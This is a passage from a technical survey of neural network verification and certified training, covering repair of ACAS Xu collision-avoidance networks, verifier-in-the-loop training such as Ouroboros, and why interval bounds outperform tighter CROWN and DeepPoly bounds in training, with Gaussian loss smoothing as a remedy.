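When Lin and colleagues began, 36 of the 45 networks had known violations and the other nine were already safe. *SpecRepair* (2021), which describes a repair method, gives the number with violations as 34. Lin and colleagues also tested ART on Collision Detection, where a network with six inputs predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. They ran every experiment with and without splitting.

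| Networks | Splitting | Proved | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 36 unsafe | yes | 36 of 36 | 96.10% |
| ACAS Xu, 36 unsafe | no | 34 of 36 (94.44%) | 94.45% |
| ACAS Xu, 9 safe | yes | 9 of 9 | 96.25% |
| ACAS Xu, 9 safe | no | 8 of 9 | 94.29% |
| Collision Detection | yes | 481 of 500 properties | 96.83% |
| Collision Detection | no | 420 of 500 properties | 86.3% |

With splitting, ART produced a proof for every ACAS Xu network. It took an average of 69 seconds per network on a single graphics processor, compared with 58 without splitting. The lowest accuracy among the 36 networks was 90.38%.

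Training with the bound in the loss, without splitting, made 42 of the 45 networks simple enough for DeepPoly to prove them safe in one pass over each region. With splitting, DeepPoly proved all 45 safe, and accuracy rose by almost two percentage points.

Collision Detection was harder. The original network satisfied 328 of the 500 properties with an accuracy of 99.87%. ART took about ten minutes to raise the number to 481, and lowered accuracy by three points. Splitting helped much more here, increasing the number of proved properties by 61 and accuracy by more than ten points. The 19 unproved properties may be false, or they may be true but too hard for DeepPoly to prove.

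These 500 properties also differ in kind from the ACAS Xu rules. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* shows that each requires robustness in a small box around a particular input. The boxes are fixed in advance, unlike those for image classifiers, so a proof from training still counts afterwards. A starting budget of 5,000 pieces allows ten per box, but halving all six input ranges once splits a box into 64. That may be one reason ART stalled.

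### What the accuracy figures measure

The training data for the original ACAS Xu networks is not public, so Lin and colleagues drew 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points uniformly from the input space and labelled them with the original networks' advice. An accuracy of 96.10% therefore means that the new network agrees with the old one on 96.10% of random inputs. It doesn't measure which network gives better advice when they disagree.

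For the 36 unsafe networks, some disagreement with the old labels could be an improvement, because those labels may be unsafe. Lin and colleagues included the nine safe networks to rule this out. Each network's test labels are its own original outputs, so leaving the safe networks unchanged would have given 100% accuracy and full safety. ART's versions averaged 96.25%. Some of the loss may come from training on only 10,000 points. The rest comes from requiring networks that DeepPoly can prove safe, since an exact verifier had already proved the originals safe. The same effect appears in the two-neuron example, where a loose bound forced a safe weight to shrink.

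Random test points also give little information about the situations that the properties cover. In property 3, the allowed directions make up about 2% of a full circle and the allowed headings less than 1%. The 300-foot range of distances is at most about half a percent of the distances that the networks handle. Together, these limits leave less than a millionth of the input space, even before the limits on speed. There is therefore less than a 1% chance that any of the 10,000 training points falls in this region. ART proves that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" there, but its training and test data don't show whether the network turns the right way.

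As in branch and bound, splitting the input region works well only when there are few inputs. Cutting each of five ranges into quarters gives 1,024 pieces, and cutting each into eighths gives 32,768, so 5,000 pieces are enough to shrink every range to between a quarter and an eighth of its width. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and 5,000 pieces are enough to halve the ranges of only 12 of them.

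*Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (2023) retested ART on ACAS Xu and found similar times, with accuracies between about 89% and 98%. The range was slightly lower with splitting than without it, so the accuracy gain that Lin and colleagues found may depend on the setup. The 2023 paper's own repair method, which retrains the existing network, took a little longer than ART and reached higher accuracy.

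### Counterexamples in place of bounds

Lin and colleagues argued that training with bounds over regions succeeds where training on individual points fails. To test this, they retrained eight ACAS Xu networks on counterexamples from the verifier ReluVal and, in a separate test, trained the same networks on 5,000 points sampled from the properties' input regions. Both methods failed in most cases and sometimes greatly reduced accuracy.

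*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tests an ACAS Xu rule that allows only "clear of conflict" or a weak left turn. The original network broke the rule on three of the sampled points, but after ordinary further training on the sample it broke the rule on 181. The paper's method calculates new weights that make the network provably satisfy the rule, but on networks of this size it can handle only two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional input region. It repaired ten such slices without causing errors elsewhere in the test.

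Boetius and colleagues had more success with counterexamples. They repaired all 34 of the ACAS Xu networks they tried, and the typical repaired network agreed with the original on 99.6% of a large grid of inputs. This weakens Lin and colleagues' general conclusion about counterexamples, but the two results are not directly comparable, because Boetius and colleagues enforced only property 2 and allowed up to three hours per network, while ART took about a minute to enforce all the properties that apply to a network.

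Such loops become more attractive as verifiers get faster. Exact verification of networks this size could take hours in 2017. ACAS Xu is still a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), where verifiers have 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about the networks. α,β-CROWN won the competition overall.

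The loop has also worked on tasks with measured data, where accuracy figures are easier to interpret. In *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023) trained networks to replace parts of databases and operating systems. Their system, Ouroboros, alternates between training and verification with the verifier Neurify, and it changes the basic loop in two ways. The verifier returns several counterexamples from different parts of the input region, and Ouroboros samples more points around each of them. Before each new verification, Ouroboros also checks the network on old counterexamples and returns to training if the network still gets them wrong.

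| Network | Inputs | Property | Ordinary training | Basic loop | Ouroboros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database index | 1 | predicted position is at most 1,000 places off | 34 s | 47 s | 47 s |
| Memory manager | 13 | predicted lifetime is at most one class off | 5 s | 175 s | 25 s |
| Query size estimator | 4 | a narrower query never gets a larger estimate | 19 s | 114 s | 43 s |
| Storage delay predictor | 9 | a longer queue never gets a shorter predicted delay | 3 s | 90 s | 47 s |
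| Bloom filter (set membership test) | 2 | at most 2.5% false positives | 1 s | over 600 s | 474 s |

All five networks passed verification. Wei and colleagues compared accuracy on ordinary test data for four of them, and each verified network was within two percentage points of an ordinary one. The storage delay predictor's accuracy rose from 96.1% to 97.7%. Longer queues do cause longer delays, so the rule gave the network correct information it had not fully learned from the data.

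Wei and colleagues also tried a loss based on bounds, similar to CROWN-IBP, for a database index with 145,000 keys. The counterexample loop produced a verified network in 4 hours, while training with the bound-based loss had not finished after 24. They attribute the loop's success to the small number of inputs, which makes good counterexamples easy to find, and to their control over how much of the training data comes from the properties.

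This is a setback for training on bounds, but it does not test ART's method. Wei and colleagues penalised the squared difference between the computed bound and the permitted limit. Their loss therefore penalises a network even when its bound is safely inside the limit, whereas ART's loss is zero once the bound is within the limit. An index also has to meet a separate requirement for every gap between neighbouring keys, about 145,000 in total, while the ACAS Xu networks have at most ten.

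A counterexample is hardest to use when the property doesn't determine the correct answer. When an index misplaces a key, the database contains the true position, which can serve as the label. But when an ACAS Xu network breaks property 3, the counterexample shows only that "clear of conflict" is wrong. Ouroboros handles such cases with a loss that measures the violation at the counterexample, much as ART does for a region.

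Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, construct a label for each counterexample. They calculate the smallest change to the network's outputs that would satisfy the property, and use the changed outputs as the correct answer. They then add at most 20 nearby points and train a new network from random weights. An exact solver verifies the network.

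They applied this to a household robot. The network receives 28 facts about a room, such as the distance to the nearest child, and rates how appropriate each of eight actions would be. It was trained on people's judgements. One property requires that mopping the floor be the least appropriate action whenever a child is within 0.6 metres. Another requires that mopping near a person never get a higher rating than mopping near an animal.

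Zavatteri and colleagues tried five network shapes with three learning rates each, and all 30 runs ended with a proof. The runs ranged from 2 rounds in 43 seconds to 136 rounds in more than 14 hours. The rule about children barely changed the error on test data. The rule about people and animals usually had little effect on it either, but in the longest run the error rose from 0.060 to 0.161. In that run the loop had added 118,480 artificial examples to a training set of 8,840 real ones, which probably explains much of the increase.

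Splitting the input region would take a lot of computation with 28 inputs. The exact solver does not need to split it, but its running time can grow quickly with the number of ReLUs. These networks had at most 100 hidden neurons, and in one run with the largest shape, verification took 5,772 of the 8,863 seconds. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 hidden neurons each but only five inputs, so splitting the input region suits them better.

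### Building the rule into the network

A network can satisfy rules like property 3 without any of this training. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* adds a final layer that checks whether the input falls under a rule and, if the network's scores break that rule, reorders them to comply. The layer keeps the network's top choice whenever the rules allow it. It made all 45 ACAS Xu networks satisfy nine of the ten properties and left their accuracy at 100%. The tenth property limits the size of a score, which reordering cannot enforce. The layer also satisfied all 500 Collision Detection properties, which shows that ART's failure on 19 of them was not caused by contradictory rules.

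The perfect accuracy on ACAS Xu is less impressive than it looks, because none of the test points required a change of advice. The comparison is also unfair to ART. The accuracies it lists for ART, 94.4% for the unsafe networks and 94.3% for the safe ones, match Lin and colleagues' results without splitting. With splitting, ART reached 96.10% and 96.25%. Even so, the correcting layer changes less of the original network's behaviour than ART does and needs no training, though it adds about a quarter of a millisecond to each use.

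More recent designs also include the constraint in training. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a trainable layer that guarantees that the outputs satisfy linear inequalities for every input. *ShardNet* (2026) allows the safe outputs to form several separate polyhedra, and uses a classification network to help choose where to project an unsafe output. The safe outputs for Property 3 have this form, because any of four other pieces of advice may outrank "clear of conflict".

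Wei and colleagues object to correcting outputs at run time because it slows down networks meant to be fast, and because developers have to keep the correction consistent with the network whenever either changes. Run-time correction also doesn't work for some properties. The robot's rule about people and animals compares the outputs for two different rooms, so a correction layer that processes one room at a time cannot detect violations. Zavatteri and colleagues showed that training with a verifier can enforce such a rule.

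The ACAS networks were originally meant to compress a table, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) returns to that purpose. It keeps a small part of the table for the inputs where the network gives different advice, and consults that part before the network. This compares the network with the table itself, which ART's accuracy figures do not. The guarantee covers only the table's grid points, not the inputs between them, whereas an earlier version certified agreement over continuous regions.

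Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, so proving all ten does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision. An encounter involves many pieces of advice, and each manoeuvre changes the inputs for the next. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) analysed whole encounters by computing reachable sets for the networks and the aircraft together. After 12 days of computation, it had proved ACAS Xu safe from 90.3% of the possible starting states. For the remaining 9.7%, it could not establish whether the aircraft would stay apart.

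## Image classifiers: why training with CROWN did worse than training with intervals

Certified training, which trains a network to lower a verifier's bound on its worst case, began with image classifiers in 2017 and 2018. Researchers naturally expected tighter bounds to train better networks, because a loose bound penalises networks that are already safe. In the two-neuron example, this penalty led IBP to cut the weight from 1.2 to 0.625.

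Early results seemed to support this. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) put a linear bound like CROWN's into the loss. They trained a classifier on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits whose pixels range from 0 to 1, and proved that if every pixel could change by up to 0.1, the network would misclassify at most 5.82% of the test images. A gradient-based attack made an ordinary network of the same design misclassify 81.68%. On unaltered test images, the new network's error was 1.80%, compared with 1.07% for the ordinary one. Training took about five hours, at least a hundred times as long as usual. In *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) trained larger networks with several kinds of enclosure that balance speed against precision.

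Later in 2018, Gowal and colleagues got better results with plain intervals, a method called interval bound propagation (IBP). For changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, they lowered the proven limit on the error from 19.32% to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they lowered it from 78.22% to 67.96% for changes of up to 8/255. They also trained MNIST networks with a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method and checked both kinds with an exact solver, so the choice of final verifier does not by itself explain IBP's better results. The IBP-trained MNIST networks had adapted so well to intervals that, for changes of up to 0.3, IBP alone could prove a limit of 8.21%, close to the exact solver's 8.05%.

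IBP's speed may explain part of its success. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the data took 3.5 seconds with IBP and two minutes with the linear bounds, which left Gowal and colleagues more time to tune IBP and train larger networks with it. But IBP also did better on networks of the same size, so network size can't be the whole explanation.

### What a perfect optimiser would do

Jovanović and colleagues (2022) called this result the paradox of certified training. They proved that a provably tighter method does at least as well as a looser one if training finds the best weights for each. With the weights that let the looser method certify the most images, the tighter method certifies all of those images and perhaps others, so its own best weights must do at least as well.

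The theorem does not apply to CROWN and IBP, because neither always gives tighter bounds than the other, but it does apply to IBP and a third method, hBox. Like CROWN, hBox keeps formulas through the linear layers and the stable ReLUs, but it bounds the output of each unstable ReLU by the constants 0 and u, its lowest and highest possible values. hBox's bounds are at least as tight as IBP's on every network, so with a perfect optimiser it should train networks at least as good as IBP's.

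### Five methods compared

Jovanović and colleagues trained networks with IBP, hBox, CROWN, DeepZ and CROWN-IBP (R). DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), where l and u are the lower and upper limits of the neuron's input. It gives the same bounds as Wong and Kolter's method. CROWN-IBP (R) trains on the CROWN-IBP bound without mixing in the plain IBP bound.

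To compare tightness, they took an ordinary MNIST network and tried to certify its test images with each method at 100 perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.07. The tightness score is the area under the curve of percentage certified against perturbation size. Dividing the score by 100 gives roughly the largest perturbation at which a method could certify an image, averaged over the test images. This is about 0.007 for IBP and 0.034 for CROWN.

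They then trained new networks on four data sets, using each method for both training and certification. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and SVHN photographs of house numbers. The dense networks have five fully connected layers, and the convolutional ones begin with layers that apply the same small filters across the whole image. The permitted change was 0.3 for the two MNIST sets and 8/255 for the others. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

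| Method | Tightness | MNIST, convolutional | MNIST, dense | Fashion, convolutional | Fashion, dense | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 74.0 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 57.0 | 47.1 | 39.6 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 40.0 | 41.1 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 64.2 | 34.0 | 35.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN/DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2 | 57.3 | 31.5 | 30.2 | 23.4 | out of memory |

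IBP did best in five of the six tests, and hBox did worse than IBP in all six despite the theorem. CROWN ran out of memory on the CIFAR-10 network, which was larger than the others.

Some of the gaps could be due to chance. Only IBP was run repeatedly, because repeating the other methods would have taken too much computation. Its 74.0% on the dense MNIST network was the best of ten runs with different random seeds, which averaged 70.7%, about the same as the single run with CROWN-IBP (R). On the dense Fashion-MNIST network, the one case where IBP did worse, it averaged 41.5%, so that result was probably due to chance too. But on the convolutional MNIST network, IBP averaged 86.1% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and its lead of about 16 points over CROWN is far larger than that variation.

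Jovanović and colleagues also attacked their networks, which helps to separate fragile networks from those that are only hard to verify. The convolutional MNIST network trained with CROWN classified only 84.3% of the images correctly under attack, so no verifier could have certified the 86.8% that IBP certified on the network trained with it. The CROWN-trained network was also less accurate on unchanged images, at 92.6% against 95.9% for the IBP-trained one. CROWN training had therefore produced a worse network, not just one that was harder to verify. The DeepZ-trained network is a less clear case, because it classified 87.0% of the images correctly under attack and a better verifier might have closed the gap.

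Using one method for both training and certification was a fair choice, since networks adapt to the method that trains them. IBP could certify only 0.4% of the images on the DeepZ-trained network, while DeepZ and CROWN each certified less than half on the IBP-trained one. CROWN did raise the DeepZ-trained network's certified accuracy to 74.0%, but that was still well behind the IBP-trained network. Zhang and colleagues had seen the same dependence on the training method when they introduced CROWN-IBP in 2019. On one of their IBP-trained networks, IBP proved that the error was at most 10.68%, while CROWN could only prove a bound of 65.26%.

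With smaller perturbations, the paradox mostly disappears. When pixels could change by only 0.1, DeepZ reached 92.5% on the dense MNIST network and CROWN 91.6%, both ahead of IBP's 89.5%. Gowal and colleagues had also found one case where IBP lost to the linear bounds, CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255. But IBP still led DeepZ by eight points on the convolutional Fashion-MNIST network. One likely reason for the smaller paradox is that smaller perturbations make fewer neurons unstable, and the five methods differ greatly only in how they treat unstable neurons.

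### Jumps in the loss

If tighter methods have good weights available but training doesn't find them, the trouble may lie in the shape of the loss. Jovanović and colleagues proposed two causes, and one is discontinuity. CROWN's bound can jump after a tiny change in the weights, as it did in the two-neuron example. A network with a single trainable number w shows how this can mislead training:

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1.

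Let w also lie between −1 and 1. The ReLU's input then ranges from w − 1 to w + 1. The ReLU gives 0 at x = −1, so the true minimum of y is 1 for every such w, and IBP computes this minimum exactly.

The lower bound CROWN computes depends on the sign of w. If w is zero or negative, the ReLU's input reaches at least as far below zero as above it, so CROWN uses the lower line with slope 0 and gets the correct bound of 1. If w is positive, CROWN uses slope 1 and gets y ≥ x + w + 1, where the right-hand side has a minimum of w. As w rises past 0, the computed bound drops from 1 to 0, although the true minimum is still 1. The computed bound returns to 1 only when w reaches 1.

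Suppose we train the network to raise this lower bound while also fitting some data. The bound is flat to the left of the jump, so its gradient there doesn't indicate that the jump is near. If fitting the data moves w to 0.1, the bound falls to 0.1. The gradient then pushes w up towards 1, even though decreasing w by 0.1 would restore the full bound at once.

The hBox bound jumps when a neuron becomes stable. For example, the difference ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), with x between −1 and 1, is always 0. While w is below 1, the neurons are unstable and hBox bounds each between 0 and 1 + w, so its lower bound on the difference is −(1 + w), which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both neurons become active over the whole range, hBox switches to exact formulas, and the bound jumps to 0. The IBP bound also approaches −2 but stays there once w reaches 1, which is looser but continuous.

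Jovanović and colleagues proved that IBP and DeepZ never jump, whatever the network. In DeepZ, the slope u/(u − l) approaches 1 as l rises to 0, and approaches 0 as u falls to 0. The two lines therefore converge to the exact function as the neuron becomes stable.

Jovanović and colleagues also looked for jumps while the dense MNIST network was training. Every 50 steps, they computed the loss at 500 points along the gradient direction and looked for changes much larger than the neighbouring ones. With hBox, most jumps occurred early and became rarer as neurons stabilised. With CROWN, more neurons stayed unstable, so there were more jumps later in training. By the end of training, networks trained with CROWN or hBox had few jumps under their own bounds, yet they still performed poorly. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that the damage had happened earlier.

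### Sensitivity to the weights

Jumps cannot explain DeepZ's poor results, because its bound is continuous. In the one-parameter network, DeepZ's lower line has slope (w + 1)/2, and the ReLU's input is at least w − 1. The lower bound on y is therefore

(w + 1)(w − 1)/2 + 1 = (w² + 1)/2.

This curve is lowest at w = 0. A gradient step that raises the bound moves a positive w towards 1 and a negative w towards −1, so the starting value of w determines where training ends. The IBP bound is flat here, so it does not move w in either direction.

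The other proposed cause is sensitivity, which measures how complicated such curves can become. Jovanović and colleagues shift all first-layer weights by δ along the gradient and write each output bound as a function of δ. This function is a polynomial or a ratio of two polynomials, and the sensitivity is the highest degree that can occur in it.

For IBP the degree is always 1. The bounds after the first layer are linear in δ. Later layers multiply these bounds by fixed weights and add them up, and a ReLU either keeps a bound or replaces it with zero. Neither step raises the degree, so the output bound is piecewise linear in δ. The degree is also 1 for hBox.

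In DeepZ, l and u are linear in δ after the first layer, so the slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of two linear expressions. The method multiplies this slope by the neuron's input, which gives degree 2. The next linear layer adds up M such ratios, where M is the number of neurons per layer, and putting them over a common denominator raises the degree to 2M. From then on, each ReLU layer can triple the degree, and the linear layer after it multiplies the degree by M again. With B such further pairs of layers, the degree is at most

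2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹.

CROWN has the same limit because its upper line is the same as DeepZ's. CROWN-IBP (R) computes its slopes from IBP's bounds, which have degree 1, so a ReLU layer adds only 1 to the degree instead of tripling it. For layers of ten neurons, the formulas give:

| ReLU layers | IBP and hBox | CROWN-IBP (R) | DeepZ and CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 210 | 600 |
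| 3 | 1 | 2,110 | 18,000 |

A function of high degree can have many local optima, where gradient descent gets stuck. But the large numbers are upper limits, and a ratio of high-degree polynomials can still be almost straight over the distance that training covers. Jovanović and colleagues also used these formulas to calculate the sensitivity they reported during training, counting only the layers with unstable neurons, so it does not measure the actual shape of the loss.

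Jovanović and colleagues showed that both problems can keep gradient descent from reaching a better solution. In a small random network, DeepZ's bound was better than IBP's at every point along the search direction, but training with DeepZ stopped at a local optimum with a worse value than training with IBP reached. In another network, CROWN's bound allowed a better solution than IBP's, but a jump in the bound led training to a worse one. They chose these as the clearest examples from a number of random networks, so the examples do not show how often this happens.

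### Attempts to repair the tighter methods

Jovanović and colleagues tried to remove the jumps and high sensitivity that might have caused the poor results. They combined different upper and lower lines for unstable, active and inactive neurons, and discarded combinations that were unsound or clearly inferior to another. They also tried switching gradually between lines and computing the hidden layers' bounds with IBP. They trained two MNIST networks with each variant, and no variant did better than IBP.

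Changing CROWN to repair one property usually damaged another. One variant always uses the lower line with slope 1, so that CROWN no longer switches between lower lines. Its bounds jump when u falls to 0, because the neuron becomes inactive and the method replaces the line with the exact value, 0. A second variant removes the jump by keeping the line for inactive neurons, but then an inactive neuron whose input is −5 counts as −5 instead of 0, and the bounds become much looser. Both variants did worse than the original CROWN.

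In a more controlled test, they started from IBP and loosened its intervals in two ways. The continuous version widens each neuron's interval by a fixed amount ω at both ends before every ReLU. The discontinuous version widens each end by an amount that repeatedly rises from 0 to ω and then drops back to 0 as the end of the interval moves. It is always tighter than the continuous version, and a setting F controls how often this drop occurs. With ω = 2, the convolutional MNIST network reached a certified accuracy of 73.4% with the continuous version, averaged over four runs. The discontinuous version reached 78.3% with F = 1, 68.0% with F = 100 and 11.3% with F = 1,000, about the level of guessing. With ω = 0.01, all versions reached 85% or 86%.

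Since the discontinuous versions have similar tightness, this is good evidence that something other than tightness can ruin training. But it does not show that the jumps are responsible. Between jumps, the widened end of the interval moves 1 + ωF times as fast as the original end, or 2,001 times as fast with ω = 2 and F = 1,000. Such steep slopes could disrupt training even without jumps.

### How far the evidence establishes causes

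The main comparison alone shows only a correlation. IBP was the only one of the five methods with both a continuous loss and low sensitivity, but it was also the loosest and simplest. The two properties also don't predict the order of the other methods. CROWN-IBP (R) has a discontinuous loss and high sensitivity, yet in four of the six tests it beat hBox, which has only the discontinuous loss, and DeepZ, which has only the high sensitivity. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how much each property contributes.

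They ruled out several simpler explanations. They repeated the MNIST experiments with four other ways of choosing the initial weights, a different penalty on large weights, larger and smaller training steps, another optimiser, and smaller shares of the data. In all 11 variations, IBP beat CROWN and DeepZ on both networks, though once by only 0.1 points.

Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2019 that linear bounds constrain the weights too strongly. They gradually raised the permitted perturbation from 0 to 0.3 while training a small MNIST network with the faster version of Wong and Kolter's method. At about 0.2, the weights in the second layer began to shrink and the error that the bound allowed began to rise. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the error did not rise much. These results are compatible with Jovanović and colleagues' account, since a poor search could also end at small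 weights. But even the best weights for CROWN and DeepZ might certify fewer images than the best weights for IBP. The theorem rules this out for hBox but not for CROWN or DeepZ, so hBox's poor results are stronger evidence of a problem with the search.

Combining CROWN with intervals can reduce this problem. In Jovanović and colleagues' tests, full CROWN-IBP training, which mixes in the plain IBP bound, beat IBP in four of six cases. On the dense MNIST network, it scored 77.9% against IBP's 74.0%.

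Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) gave more direct evidence about the causes in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. When they smoothed the loss, DeepPoly training outperformed IBP. Most developers have kept using intervals, though, and methods such as SABR and MTL-IBP limit how strongly IBP constrains the network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes IBP as the core of all recent leading methods, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes IBP's popularity to how well it suits optimisation.

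## Smoothing the loss so that networks can be trained with DeepPoly bounds

If the shape of the loss is what makes training with tight bounds fail, changing that shape should help even when the bounds stay the same. Balauca and colleagues tested this with Gaussian loss smoothing, which replaces the loss at the current weights W with an average over random changes to them:

L_σ(W) = average of L(W + δ),

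where δ adds to each weight an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The random changes occur only in training. A verifier afterwards checks the network with its actual weights, so smoothing has no effect on the validity of the proof.

Averaging removes jumps, because a small change in W only slightly changes how often the random weights fall on each side of a jump. Balauca and colleagues proved that L_σ is continuous and infinitely differentiable, provided that the original loss does not grow extremely fast as the weights increase. If the weights stay within fixed limits, the slope of L_σ is limited too. They also addressed sensitivity, the tendency of tight bounds to create many local minima, by proving that smoothing makes each local minimum shallower relative to its surroundings. For this part, they considered one minimum by itself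 and assumed that σ is small enough for the loss elsewhere to be negligible, so the result doesn't guarantee that training will end at a better minimum.

The one-parameter network y = ReLU(x + w) + 1 shows what smoothing can do. At w = 0.1, the gradient of CROWN's lower bound pushes w up, away from the better bound just across the jump at 0. After smoothing, the slope of the bound is

Φ(w/σ) − φ(w/σ)/σ,

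where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(t) is the area under it to the left of t. The term Φ(w/σ) is the average of the ordinary slopes, which are 0 to the left of the jump and 1 to the right. The other term comes from the jump. With σ = 0.25, the slope at w = 0.1 is 0.66 − 1.47, or about −0.82, so a gradient step that raises the smoothed bound now lowers w.

This depends on a suitable σ. At w = 0.1 with σ = 0.01, the random changes almost never reach the jump, so the slope is 1, the same as without smoothing. With σ = 1, the slope at w = −0.1 is about +0.06, so training would push w up through the jump from a point where the bound was already 1.

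Balauca and colleagues saw the same pattern when they plotted the DeepPoly loss around a small trained classifier. A σ of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 made the plotted loss almost flat. But in training, values between 0.001 and 0.01 worked best, so such plots are a poor guide to choosing σ.

### PGPE and RGS

The exact average is too hard to compute for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimated its gradient in two ways. One is PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), an existing algorithm that needs only the values of the loss. It draws random changes δᵢ, computes the loss at W + δᵢ and W − δᵢ, and adds up the terms

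δᵢ · (L(W + δᵢ) − L(W − δᵢ)).

PGPE therefore weights each random direction in proportion to how much the loss changes along it. If w = 0.1 and δ = 0.2 in the example, the bound is 0.3 at w + δ = 0.3 and 1 at w − δ = −0.1, so PGPE correctly lowers w. PGPE also adjusts σ during training.

PGPE never differentiates the bound, so any verifier can supply it, including α-CROWN, branch and bound, or a method with joint constraints on several neurons. The drawback is that each step explores few directions. Balauca and colleagues computed 256 losses per step, which gives 128 directions, but even their small MNIST network had 5,200 weights.

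The other algorithm, RGS (randomized gradient smoothing), averages ordinary gradients computed at randomly changed weights. Each gradient covers all the weights, and two samples per step were enough, so RGS only doubles the computation. But it requires a differentiable bound, and an ordinary gradient contains no information about jumps. At the same two points in the example, w = 0.3 and w = −0.1, the slopes are 1 and 0. Their average of 0.5 raises w, which is the wrong direction. More samples would not help, because the average approaches Φ(w/σ), which lacks the jump term.

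Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS does not recover the smoothed gradient when the loss jumps. If the loss is the sum of a continuous function and a step function, RGS minimises the continuous function. This works if the two functions have their minima in similar places. With more than one weight, the loss may not split up this way, and the result then depends on where training starts and which path it takes.

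### Small networks

Balauca and colleagues first trained CNN3, a small convolutional network, with ordinary gradients and with PGPE. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

| Data and perturbation | IBP, ordinary | DeepPoly, ordinary | IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
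| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

A single strong verifier, MN-BaB, checked all of these networks by branch and bound. The 2022 study by Jovanović and colleagues had instead certified each network with the method used to train it, so a loose bound could lower a method's score in the final check as well as in training. With the shared verifier, ordinary IBP training still beat ordinary DeepPoly training in every row, but in two of the four by only about one point. On MNIST with changes of 0.3, the gap was over ten points, compared with about 16 for a convolutional network in the 2022 study, though the networks differed too.

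With PGPE, DeepPoly beat IBP in all four rows. It also beat IBP with ordinary gradients for the two smaller perturbations, but IBP with ordinary gradients remained the best for the two larger ones.

This reversal happened partly because PGPE made IBP three to four points worse. One reason may be that, to save time, Balauca and colleagues started the PGPE runs from networks already trained on images altered by an attack. Such networks usually have very loose interval bounds, so training with IBP had more to correct than training with DeepPoly.

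RGS gives a cleaner comparison because its runs started from the same kind of initial weights as ordinary certified training. On MNIST with changes of 0.1, certified accuracy was 90.46% with IBP, 90.71% with CROWN-IBP and 91.88% with DeepPoly. Tighter bounds now gave higher accuracy, and smoothing lowered IBP's accuracy by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that DeepPoly's earlier disadvantage came from the search for weights and not from the bounds.

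It is less clear which fault in the loss was responsible. RGS improved DeepPoly training even though it cannot correct for jumps, so its benefit must come from something else, such as averaging out local minima. Jumps may also matter. On CNN3-tiny, a network with only 1,100 weights, certified accuracy on MNIST was 68.47% with ordinary DeepPoly training, 82.66% with RGS and 85.00% with PGPE, which does take jumps into account. But PGPE also had the advantages of longer runs and a trained starting network. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, where CNN3 has 6,800 weights and 128 directions cover little of the space, RGS beat PGPE by 41.14% to 38.95%. Balauca and colleagues say that the paradox may have other causes too.

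They also trained CNN3-tiny with α-CROWN, the version of CROWN that optimises its slopes. They allowed only one optimisation step to limit the computation. Every slope started at 1/2 and moved by 1/2, so it ended at 0 or 1, as in DeepPoly, but in α-CROWN the choice between the two depended on their effect on the final bound. Certified accuracy rose from 85.00% to 85.15%, and natural accuracy from 91.94% to 92.15%. The gain in certified accuracy is 15 images out of 10,000, which could easily be due to chance.

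### Deeper networks

Bounding errors can grow exponentially with depth, so tight bounds should matter more in deeper networks. Balauca and colleagues used RGS to train the five-layer network CNN5 and a wider version, CNN5-L. They compared the results with those of leading interval-based methods, including MTL-IBP, which mixes the IBP loss with the loss on attacked images. These are the results, in percent, for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255. The figures for the larger CNN7 come from earlier work.

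| Network | Weights | Training | Natural accuracy | Correct under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 | 281,000 | IBP | 54.92 | 45.36 | 45.36 |
| CNN5 | 281,000 | MTL-IBP | 67.03 | 55.18 | 53.81 |
| CNN5 | 281,000 | DeepPoly | 65.43 | 54.10 | 53.16 |
| CNN5 | 281,000 | DeepPoly with RGS | 67.88 | 56.12 | 54.91 |
| CNN5-L | 1.25 million | MTL-IBP | 70.60 | 59.05 | 56.36 |
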